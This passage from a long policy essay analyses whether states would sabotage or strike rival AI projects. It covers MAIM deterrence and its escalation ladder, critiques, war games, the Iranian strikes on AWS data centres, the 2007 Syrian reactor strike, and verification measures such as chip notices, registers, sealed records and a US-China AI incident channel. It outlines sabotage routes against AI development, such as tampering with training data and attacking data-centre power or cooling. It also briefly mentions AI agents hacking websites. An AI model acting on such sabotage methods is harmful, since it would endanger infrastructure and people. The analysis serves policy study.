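In the invented case, the first variable weighs heavily against an attack. State B has moved about 0.1% of the world's frontier AI chips, and the new site would probably struggle to train a leading model from scratch. To have a reason to attack, State A would have to believe that B's existing model was already dangerous, or that the site was part of a much larger effort.

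### MAIM and its ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are much more likely to act. They expect any aggressive bid for AI dominance to provoke sabotage, because a rival with superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) could threaten a country's survival. MAIM, the doctrine from the first section, is meant to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable deterrent.

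Under MAIM, rivals would watch one another's chips, computing power and data centres, and also what AI developers' scientists were working on. A state that saw a bid for dominance could respond in increasingly severe ways:

1. It spies on the project to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Its hackers or agents secretly spoil the work, for example by tampering with the training data.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons.
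4. It attacks the data centre physically.
5. It widens the conflict or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They want states to learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers.

State A has already taken the first step by spying on B. The second step, sabotage, might do little lasting damage, because B could restart from a checkpoint saved before the tampering, unless A's hackers had reached that copy too. The threat of sabotage therefore gives B a good defensive reason to send a checkpoint to another site, which is one of the movements that alarmed A.

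A physical attack might only delay a large AI programme. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year. If an attack destroyed 90% of the stock but new chips arrived as planned, the country would have 110% of its original stock a year later. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would also have to stop the supply of new chips or keep bombing data centres as they opened. Either would be much harder to pass off as a single limited strike.

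### The hair-trigger objection

Within days of the MAIM proposal, three RAND researchers criticized it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point in AI development at which an attack should begin. Michael Mazarr restates these main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

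The RAND team worried most that these unclear triggers would lead each side to study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Small errors could add up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that two rivals each make 100 ambiguous movements of chips a year, and each judges the other's movements correctly 99.9% of the time. Each side would then have about a 10% chance of making at least one serious mistake in a year, and the chance that at least one side did so would be about 18%.

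AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example close to the invented case. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

The same essay warns that a state watching chips could also miss a real threat. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed much less hardware than American companies used for comparable models. If State B found a similar way to use less hardware, it might make its most important progress without moving any chips.

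The essay also predicts something like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side is tempted to strike first because it expects the other to attack any project that looks close to superintelligence.

### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, they argue, would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' models. In their view, a series of smaller, escalating steps gives frightened governments options to try before missile strikes.

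They also say the clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of this process and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. AI Frontiers is less confident that rivals could react in time, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" that lasts only minutes, hours or days.

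This trigger is clearer than "a bid for dominance", but A would find it hard to observe from outside. AI already helps companies with their research, so A would have to establish that people had stopped directing the work. Automated researchers would also spend much of their time running finished models, as a chatbot service does, so A couldn't tell whether the copies of B's model at the new site were designing a better model or answering customers' questions.

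Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to discuss particular developments as they arise, so that each side learns what the other will not accept. This is a fair answer to the demand for a precise trigger, but a data centre can switch from commercial work to automated research without looking any different, whereas a cyberattack that blacks out half a country is obvious.

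Their least convincing argument is that if a rival hardens its AI development against attack while rejecting transparency and negotiations, despite earlier acts of sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Any state that had already suffered sabotage would want stronger protection, and it might refuse to let the saboteur inspect its facilities. As the previous sections explained, such secrecy is weak evidence of hostile preparation. If states following MAIM treat it as strong evidence, they could create the hair-trigger balance that MAIM's critics fear.

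The two camps disagree partly about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects progress to come in many steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country absolute power. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could not overcome. A government can usually safely wait for better evidence if Mazarr is right. Waiting could be very harmful if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, but so could a mistaken attack.

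### Preparing to withstand a rival's lead

Other proposals would make a strike less attractive by making a rival's success less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to focus on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whoever leads, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

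Better defences raise the threshold by reducing *D*, the loss that a state would suffer from a hostile rival's project. Suppose A's threshold is 4%, and new defences cut *D* from 1,000 to 500. The threshold doubles to 8%, just above A's estimate of 7.5% in the case where army officers have taken over the site. If B protected its own site so well that A's chance of destroying it fell from 50% to 25%, the threshold would double again, to 16%.

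Mazarr recommends a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It includes hiding, dispersing and duplicating parts of American AI infrastructure, and formally promising not to attack China's. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which depended on each side knowing that the other could survive an attack and retaliate.

Under these proposals, the AI industry would be hidden and dispersed. Beijing would view it much as State A views State B's unannounced site, and Hendrycks and Khoja might treat it as evidence of a bid for dominance. Resilience could still be the safer policy, because a well-protected country has less need to attack in a crisis. But its rival would see the protective measures years before it could be sure of their purpose.

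### War games and exercises

Analysts can also put people in an invented crisis and watch what they recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in a RAND series on the arrival of AGI. Participants advised an imaginary American president in a discussion led by someone playing the National Security Advisor.

In the first turn, participants received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants had to decide whether the technical claims were true and what it would mean if China reached AGI first.

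Their advice depended heavily on their beliefs about that last question. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about AGI matter, though an aggressive response in the exercise could mean faster American development as well as action against China.

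RAND's summary of the scenario mentions no ambiguous movement of chips or checkpoints. The players learned China's aim from an intelligence report, so they did not have to infer it from lorries and an unannounced building, as State A must. Six runs are also far too few to estimate how often an attack would happen. Even if no group had recommended an attack, the true share of groups that would do so could be as high as 39%, because six runs would still produce no such recommendation about 5% of the time.

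*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, another exercise in the series. The players acted as a committee of senior American security officials, and much of their task was to work out who was responsible for an attack. The same problem would arise under MAIM. If one of B's training runs failed, B might not know whether A had sabotaged it or its own engineers had made a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even when nobody can identify the saboteur, but the same uncertainty means that A could be blamed for an accident.

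Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game in which typically four teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and technology companies. According to the game's developers, teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI".

This seems to conflict with Burdette and Demelash, who think the state in front is more likely to attack, but the two findings are about different things. The game's rules make transformative AI a real prospect, so players don't have to wonder whether it will ever arrive, whereas a government would. Players also risk nothing by going to war, while a real leader would have to think about retaliation, dead soldiers and the next election. The game shows that intelligent people can persuade themselves to attack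 under these conditions, but not how often governments would do so.

The next useful exercise might be one that CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends to American policymakers, which would explore "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". The recommendation doesn't say that the United States should intervene or that intervention would mean bombing. The same list also recommends creating diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

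CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. It warns that AGI may not arrive in a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival. An exercise that reflected this uncertainty would give players the kind of evidence State A has, including some movements with innocent explanations, and record how many of those they mistook for a threat. If China learned of the exercise, however, it might reasonably wonder whether the United States was preparing for a real attack.

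### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Real attacks on data centres began in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026).

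*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks caused failures in banking, payments and other services. The attacks disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

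Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun. Brookings describes the strikes as a response to Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and reports that Iranian state media said Iran attacked the facility in Bahrain for supporting American military and intelligence operations. At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 American technology companies. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* reports that the Guard accused them of supplying targeting data for the assassination of Iranians.

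AI may have been part of this motive. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, though it did not say whether the strikes had affected its operations. But even if Iran hoped to interrupt the military's use of Claude, it was attacking something it believed its enemy was using in the war, not trying to stop a future shift in power. Damaging three data centres that served banks and delivery companies in the Gulf could hardly have slowed American AI research, most of which takes place in the United States.

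Later claims fit the same pattern of retaliation. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July the Revolutionary Guard said it had fired cruise missiles at what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) says this was in return for an alleged American attack on Iran's Darkhovin nuclear project. The Guard had already claimed in the spring to have destroyed an Amazon facility in Bahrain, so it may have exaggerated at least one of these claims.

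The strikes are strong evidence that data centres are vulnerable. An attacker can disable one by damaging its transformers or cooling equipment, without destroying any chips. In March, water from the fire suppression systems added to the damage. A long-range attack drone can cost tens of thousands of dollars, about as much as one or two of a data centre's chips. Brookings warns that even expensive air defences may not reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

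Destroying a data center is still easier than stopping the work done there. After drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations, customers moved their work to other regions. State B could likewise move a checkpoint to another site and continue the work, if it had enough chips there.

The war also suggests that *K*, the cost of a strike, could include retaliation against data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call that action preemption, but it would be preventive under the definitions in the first section. Iran had no nuclear weapons, yet it could still strike commercial data centres in other countries. If State A bombed State B's new site, the data centres of A's companies would be obvious targets for retaliation.

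### The Syrian reactor in 2007

Israel's attack on a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, is a closer parallel to State A's decision. Early in 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside the building. They showed what looked like a nuclear reactor, similar to the one North Korea had used to make plutonium. Israel shared the evidence with the United States and asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site.

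American intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. To make a bomb, Syria would have needed a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and nobody had found one there. Bush declined to attack without a firmer judgement about the weapons programme and proposed diplomatic pressure instead. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

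The two governments disagreed much less about the evidence than about how certain they needed to be. Syria was Israel's neighbour and had formally been at war with it for decades, so a Syrian nuclear bomb was a far greater danger to Israel than to the United States. Israel also thought it had little time, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material. Washington had recently been wrong about Iraq's weapons, which made another attack based on disputed intelligence look especially damaging.

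All four of Burdette and Demelash's variables favoured an Israeli strike. A nuclear-armed Syria would have changed the balance of power, and the two countries already expected to fight again. The reactor was a single building that had taken years to construct, so destroying it would set Syria back a long way. Israel reduced the risk of retaliation by saying nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria's president not to respond. Syria did not strike back. It denied that the building was a reactor, but in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that it very likely had been.

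The Syrian case shows that a government may attack before it has established what a facility is for. State A would have weaker grounds for attacking, however. The Syrian building had no power lines to carry electricity to customers and seemed poorly suited to research, so there were few innocent explanations for a hidden reactor, whereas there are many for a building full of AI chips. A strike might also leave copies of B's model intact, and B might be much better able to retaliate than Syria was.

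Attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, but President Johnson decided against it. If B has nuclear weapons, its position is more like that of the United States or China today than Syria's in 2007, so an open attack is less likely.

### How far the evidence reaches

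The absence of known attacks on AI programmes so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack were 5% a year, the chance of four years without one would be about 81%. At 1% a year, it would be about 96%. Such a short record therefore can't show whether the risk is serious or very small. The record may also be incomplete, since a state that secretly sabotaged a rival's training run would have good reason to hide it.

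RAND's judgement that war is unlikely is the best general estimate available, but it depends on leaders' beliefs about AI, which could change much faster than the balance of power. The exercises help to show which beliefs push people towards force, while the Gulf strikes and the Syrian case show that governments are willing to hit data centres in wartime and suspected weapons sites in peacetime. No government is yet known to have bombed a data centre in peacetime because of what its models might become.

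In the invented case, State A would very probably not bomb B's new site on the evidence it has. The site is small, nobody has seen B's forces go on alert, and retaliation would likely do A serious harm. Espionage and covert sabotage are more plausible because A could deny them. But B would learn from them how to hide its next movement better, and A would then have to judge that movement with even less information.

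## Notifying, inspecting and talking about transfers

State B never explained its lorries because no agreement required it to. If the two governments had agreed in advance which movements to announce, State A's officers could have checked the lorries against a notice. Rival states already have such arrangements for missiles and military exercises, although the nuclear ones are in poor condition. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

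### How missile-launch notices work

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area, but not the missile's design or the reason for the launch.

Each side can check these notices with its own satellites and radars. A missile flying in the wrong direction would reveal a false notice within minutes, and an unannounced launch would be conspicuous.

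The notice also has to reach the people doing the monitoring. In January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

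Launch notices have outlasted more ambitious measures. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it stopped exchanging data under the treaty but said it would keep announcing launches. The notices reveal little, so neither side gives up much by continuing them.

### Advance notice of chips and checkpoints

A and B could write a similar rule for AI chips. Suppose each has to announce any movement of more than 1,000 chips three days before it starts. B's notice would give:

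- the number and type of chips
- the data centre they are leaving and the region they are going to
- the dates of the first and last loads
- the owner and the general purpose, such as backup or commercial service

A could check most of this. If B announced 5,000 chips, power use at the old site should fall by 7.5 megawatts. If it fell by 30 megawatts, A would want B to explain the 15,000 chips it had not announced. The stated purpose is much harder to check, for the reasons given in the section on hostile preparation.

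B could also stay under the limit by moving 999 chips at a time, which would take 21 trips for all 20,000. The rule should therefore count everything that moves within, say, 90 days.

A can infer almost nothing from B's silence now, but that silence could then become strong evidence. Suppose B would fail to send a notice in 60% of hostile cases and, through clerical mistakes, in 5% of innocent ones. A missing notice then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises A's estimate of hostile preparation from 2% to about 20%. A notice that arrives on time lowers the estimate from 2% to just under 1%. But if B's officials forget to send notices for 30% of innocent movements, a missing notice raises the estimate only to 4%, so the arrangement is of little use until both bureaucracies are reliable.

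Notices of checkpoint copies would be far weaker, because A would seldom discover that B had failed to send one. Requiring notice of every copy made during training would also give A more notices than it could review, so a sensible rule would cover only finished models sent to a new site. B could include the file's hash in each notice for inspectors to check later.

### A shared register

Between movements, A would use a register to see what B has. Each entry would give a site's region, its owner and the number of chips there. For a checkpoint store, it would give the hashes of the models and the number of copies B declares.

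New START had a register of this kind for missiles and bombers. Between 2011 and 2023 the two countries sent each other more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections to check them. Neither government knew which base the other would inspect next, so inspectors did not have to visit every base.

The same method would expose false entries for chips. If B registered 40 sites and lied about four of them, inspectors who visited ten at random would have about a 70% chance of visiting at least one of the four. These inspections would not reach a site that B had left off the register. If A found such a site by other means, B would find it harder to excuse the omission than a late notice, since it would have had months or years to correct the register.

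A register of checkpoints could show that B had lied if an unlisted copy turned up, but never that the list was complete.

### Inspection on request

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The convention's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote. Under a procedure called managed access, the host may protect its secrets by covering equipment, switching off computers and letting inspectors choose rooms at random.

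No member has ever made such a request. An accuser might have to hint at how it learned about the site, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The unused right may still deter some cheating, but State A shouldn't expect inspections to happen just because the legal text allows them.

For AI, B would have to let inspectors into the building to count the chips, read their serial numbers and see who works there. Any delay between the request and the visit would give B time to remove chips or checkpoints. Under the chemical convention, the host can keep inspectors out of the site itself for up to four and a half days after they arrive in the country. To empty a site of 20,000 chips in that time, B would have to send out a lorry about every two hours, and A's satellites would probably see them. A checkpoint would be easier to remove, because an engineer could carry it out in a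 briefcase.

A refusal would count against B, but less so if A had asked to enter a missile base that also held some servers. A yearly quota on inspections would give A less opportunity to use them for general spying and B fewer excuses for refusing.

### The test-ban talks

Disagreement about inspection limited what the first nuclear test ban covered. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on ending all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but their instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded the inspectors as spies.

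The talks became a dispute over how many visits inspectors could make each year. The Americans asked for as many as 20 and had come down to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three because he had understood from American representatives that this would be enough, and he felt cheated when Kennedy's government turned it down. Agreeing on a number would still have left open how large an area the inspectors could search and who would choose it.

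In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. The nuclear powers later carried out well over a thousand tests underground.

A and B could make a similar bargain, perhaps quickly, by covering large movements of chips and leaving out checkpoint copies. But after the 1963 treaty, activity moved to what the treaty left out, and B would have good reason to do its most sensitive work with copied models and small groups of chips.

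### Why thorough inspection is dangerous to accept

The Soviet fear of spies was one case of a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, without revealing so much that it endangers that state. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the rivals go on arming even though an agreement would save both money. They found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

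Iraq's fears had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection effort to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein.

A state could use a register of its rival's chip sites and checkpoint stores to choose targets. Suppose B has two sites and either would be enough for a hostile plan. If A doesn't know where the second one is, it can't stop the plan by force and has no reason to try. If the register gives A the address, a strike looks worthwhile whenever A puts the chance of hostile preparation above 8%. This is the threshold given earlier for two sites when A's loss from such preparation would be 1,000.

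B therefore gains from disclosure only if it keeps A's estimate below that level. An inspection that found nothing alarming would probably do so. But if the inspectors reported ambiguous findings that left A's estimate at 10%, B would have been safer keeping the site secret.

The list gives away much more about small sites and checkpoint stores, whose main protection is that nobody knows where they are, than about large data centres, which satellites can often find anyway. A government that believes it is ahead also has other kinds of secrets to lose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump explaining why he would limit what the United States shares with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

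India and Pakistan, though hostile, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged the coordinates of the sites covered. Neither can confirm that the other's list is complete. The precedent is encouraging, but each country can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and each government presumably already knew about many of the other's sites. B might accept a chip register more readily if A promised not to attack the listed sites, though A could break that promise and would still have the addresses.

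### Regions, sealed records and neutral inspectors

B could disclose the region a site is in but not its address. If B covers a million square kilometres, a region of 200 by 200 kilometres is 4% of the country. That is enough for A to match a notice with a new source of heat. It also cuts the area A's satellites have to search by 96%, so a 30-megawatt site might not stay hidden for long. Larger regions would protect B better, but A could check less. Disclosing only the region of a drive in a safe would protect it almost completely, but A would have almost no way to check it.

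Sealed records would let B commit to an address without revealing it. B writes down the address, the serial numbers and the purpose of a movement, and sends A only a hash of the record. If B opens the record in a dispute, a matching hash proves that B wrote its explanation before A complained. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a scheme of this kind for nuclear declarations in 2019.

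B has to add a long random number to each record before calculating the hash. Otherwise A could calculate the hash of every address in the country and see which one matched. An ordinary computer could do this for ten million buildings in seconds.

A sealed record can still contain a lie, and B can refuse to open it. The two governments would have to agree in advance what counts as a dispute, or A could claim one whenever it wanted to read a record.

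Neutral inspectors could visit the site and tell A only whether it matched the record. A would have to trust them to notice a deception, and B would have to trust them to keep the address secret. Few countries have many engineers who understand large AI data centres and have no ties to A's or B's companies. A could also follow the inspectors' cars by satellite, so the inspectors might have to visit several buildings on each trip to hide which one mattered.

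### The Yinhe in 1993

Saudi Arabia once hosted an inspection of this kind. In July 1993 the United States told China it had intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. The two chemicals have civilian uses but can also be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China investigated and denied that the chemicals were on board.

American ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* towards the Persian Gulf. Countries along its route would not let it dock, so it waited at sea for about three weeks. China then agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the cargo with American technical experts present, and on 4 September representatives of all three governments signed a report stating that neither chemical was on board.

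That settled what the ship was carrying, but not why American intelligence had been so confident, or whether somebody had planned to send the chemicals and changed their mind. It also didn't rule out wrongdoing in the rest of China's trade with Iran. In 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on several Chinese people and companies for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme.

China demanded an apology and compensation. Washington refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence that turned out to be wrong. Many people in China still remember the affair as a humiliation. Chinese accounts often say that the Americans cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and give this as one reason China built its own system.

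If State A stopped B's lorries on a mistaken tip, B would probably be slower to admit inspectors the next time. B might take less offence if the stop followed an agreed procedure, since B would have accepted the obligation and could use the procedure itself. The *Yinhe* inspectors also had an easier job than inspectors of a data centre would, because they were looking for two named chemicals in a fixed set of containers. Inspectors at B's new site would find the chips that everyone expected, and A would still want to know what B meant to do with them.

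### A crisis line

An inspection takes days to arrange, and A may want an answer sooner. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The next year, the two governments set up a direct link between their leaders.

The United States and the Soviet Union added a more routine channel in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange short messages in a fixed format at all hours. She thinks the format is itself useful because governments have to work out technical and organisational details before they can fill it in. For A and B, a form might have fields for the site, the number of chips and the time of the movement. To fill it in, A would have to disclose part of what it had seen, which could help B hide the next movement.

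A communication line also needs a deadline for replies. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building rules, a country can ask another to explain unusual military activity and should get an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops near its borders. Russia gave no explanation and invaded on 24 February.

But in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and no attack followed. A missing reply is therefore alarming mainly when the other evidence is too, as in the Ukrainian case, where well over 100,000 soldiers were already in place. A false reply may be more useful to A than none, because it gives A specific claims to check against power use, serial numbers or a sealed record.

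Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis comes. Regular contact would also show A how long B normally takes to answer, which A would need to know to interpret a delay.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed to create a crisis line for AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides will hold an AI dialogue and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same wording but refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". It also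 records an agreement between the leaders to use that name, which the Chinese text does not mention. Taken literally, "super intelligence" would exclude most AI systems, but Trump seems to mean it just as a better name for AI.

Neither text defines "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the fund manager Stephen Wu asking whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

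Officials and analysts have mostly talked about AI systems that do damage, and a checkpoint copied to another city has not yet done any. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

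It is less clear whether the mechanism covers a stolen model. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a mechanism for national security incidents, which could certainly include the theft of a leading model. But if Washington suspected Beijing of the theft, it would be using the mechanism to make an accusation, and the two governments have not said whether they intend that use. The mechanism almost certainly doesn't cover a state's own movement of chips or checkpoints. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that American export controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks, which left the most contested chip transfers for another forum.

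The person who answers may also know nothing about the transfer. Al-Sayed points out that the nuclear centres report on governments' own weapons, whereas private companies do most of the leading AI research, and that some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell the other side. An official in State B who hadn't heard about the lorries might honestly deny that anything had moved, and State A would think the official was lying.

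Each side also has to send the right officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November 2026, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert.

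Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. These statements are about how to use AI and give neither side a way to ask about a shipment. Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced new limits on rented computing power, which two Chinese ministries opposed.

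Christopher LaRoche called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. He warned that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times, which reports his article, connects it with recent cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked into websites. State B would have the same difficulty reassuring State A about its new site. A hotline would let B explain the site quickly, but A would still need a way to check the explanation.

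Another part of the September agreement may suit transfers better. According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If the memorandum allowed it, officers could reasonably use such a hotline to ask why soldiers were guarding a data centre.

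### The invented case with the arrangements in place

Suppose A and B have agreed to three days' notice of large movements, a register by region, sealed records, three inspections a year by a neutral country, and a crisis line with a 24-hour deadline. B's registered chips respond to a daily signal that shows where they are. The owner of B's data centre wants to move 20,000 chips to a backup site. It files the plan with B's government ten days ahead, and A automatically receives the hash of the filing, but an official forgets to send A the notice.

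The lorries leave at the same rate as before, about ten a week with 400 chips each.

| Hour | Event | A's estimate of hostile preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first lorry leaves | 2% |
| 48 | The daily check finds 1,200 chips silent, and A has no notice | 20% |
| 49 | A sends a question over the crisis line | 20% |
| 50 | B's duty officer confirms receipt but knows nothing about the move | 20% |
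| 57 | B's government reaches the owner and stops the lorries after four loads | 20% |
| 60 | B sends the late notice and opens the sealed filing | 7.5% |
| 61 | A requests an inspection | 7.5% |
| 133 | The neutral inspectors reach the new site | 7.5% |
| 145 | They report that the chips and the checkpoint match B's records | 1.3% |
| 150 | The lorries start again | 1.3% |

At hour 48, the agreement has made matters worse. Without it, A would have seen a few lorries and kept its estimate close to 2%. Instead, a clerk's mistake has pushed the estimate to 20%, far above the 4% at which a strike looked worthwhile in the earlier example. But A has good reason to wait, because an answer is due within a day and a strike on the new site would destroy at most 1,200 chips, leaving the other 18,800 where they are.

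The sealed filing helps because its hash is older than A's question, but it doesn't prove B innocent, since a government planning an attack might prepare a cover story in advance. If 90% of innocent governments and 30% of hostile ones could produce such a filing, A should divide the odds that B is hostile by three, which lowers the probability to 7.5%. The inspection is stronger evidence. If an innocent site would pass 90% of the time and a hostile one 15%, A should divide the odds by six, which lowers the probability to 1.3%, below A's starting estimate.

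The inspectors count 1,600 chips in 200 servers, compare their serial numbers with the register and check the model's hash. They can't tell whether B made another copy of the model at hour 1.

If B had not answered at all, A's estimate would have risen further. Suppose half of hostile governments would miss the deadline, and 10% of innocent ones would too, because of a holiday or a quarrel between ministries. By hour 73, A would put the chance of hostile preparation at 55%. It would then probably ask its head of government to call B's directly. It would probably also put its forces on alert in case the call went badly, and B would see the alert by satellite.

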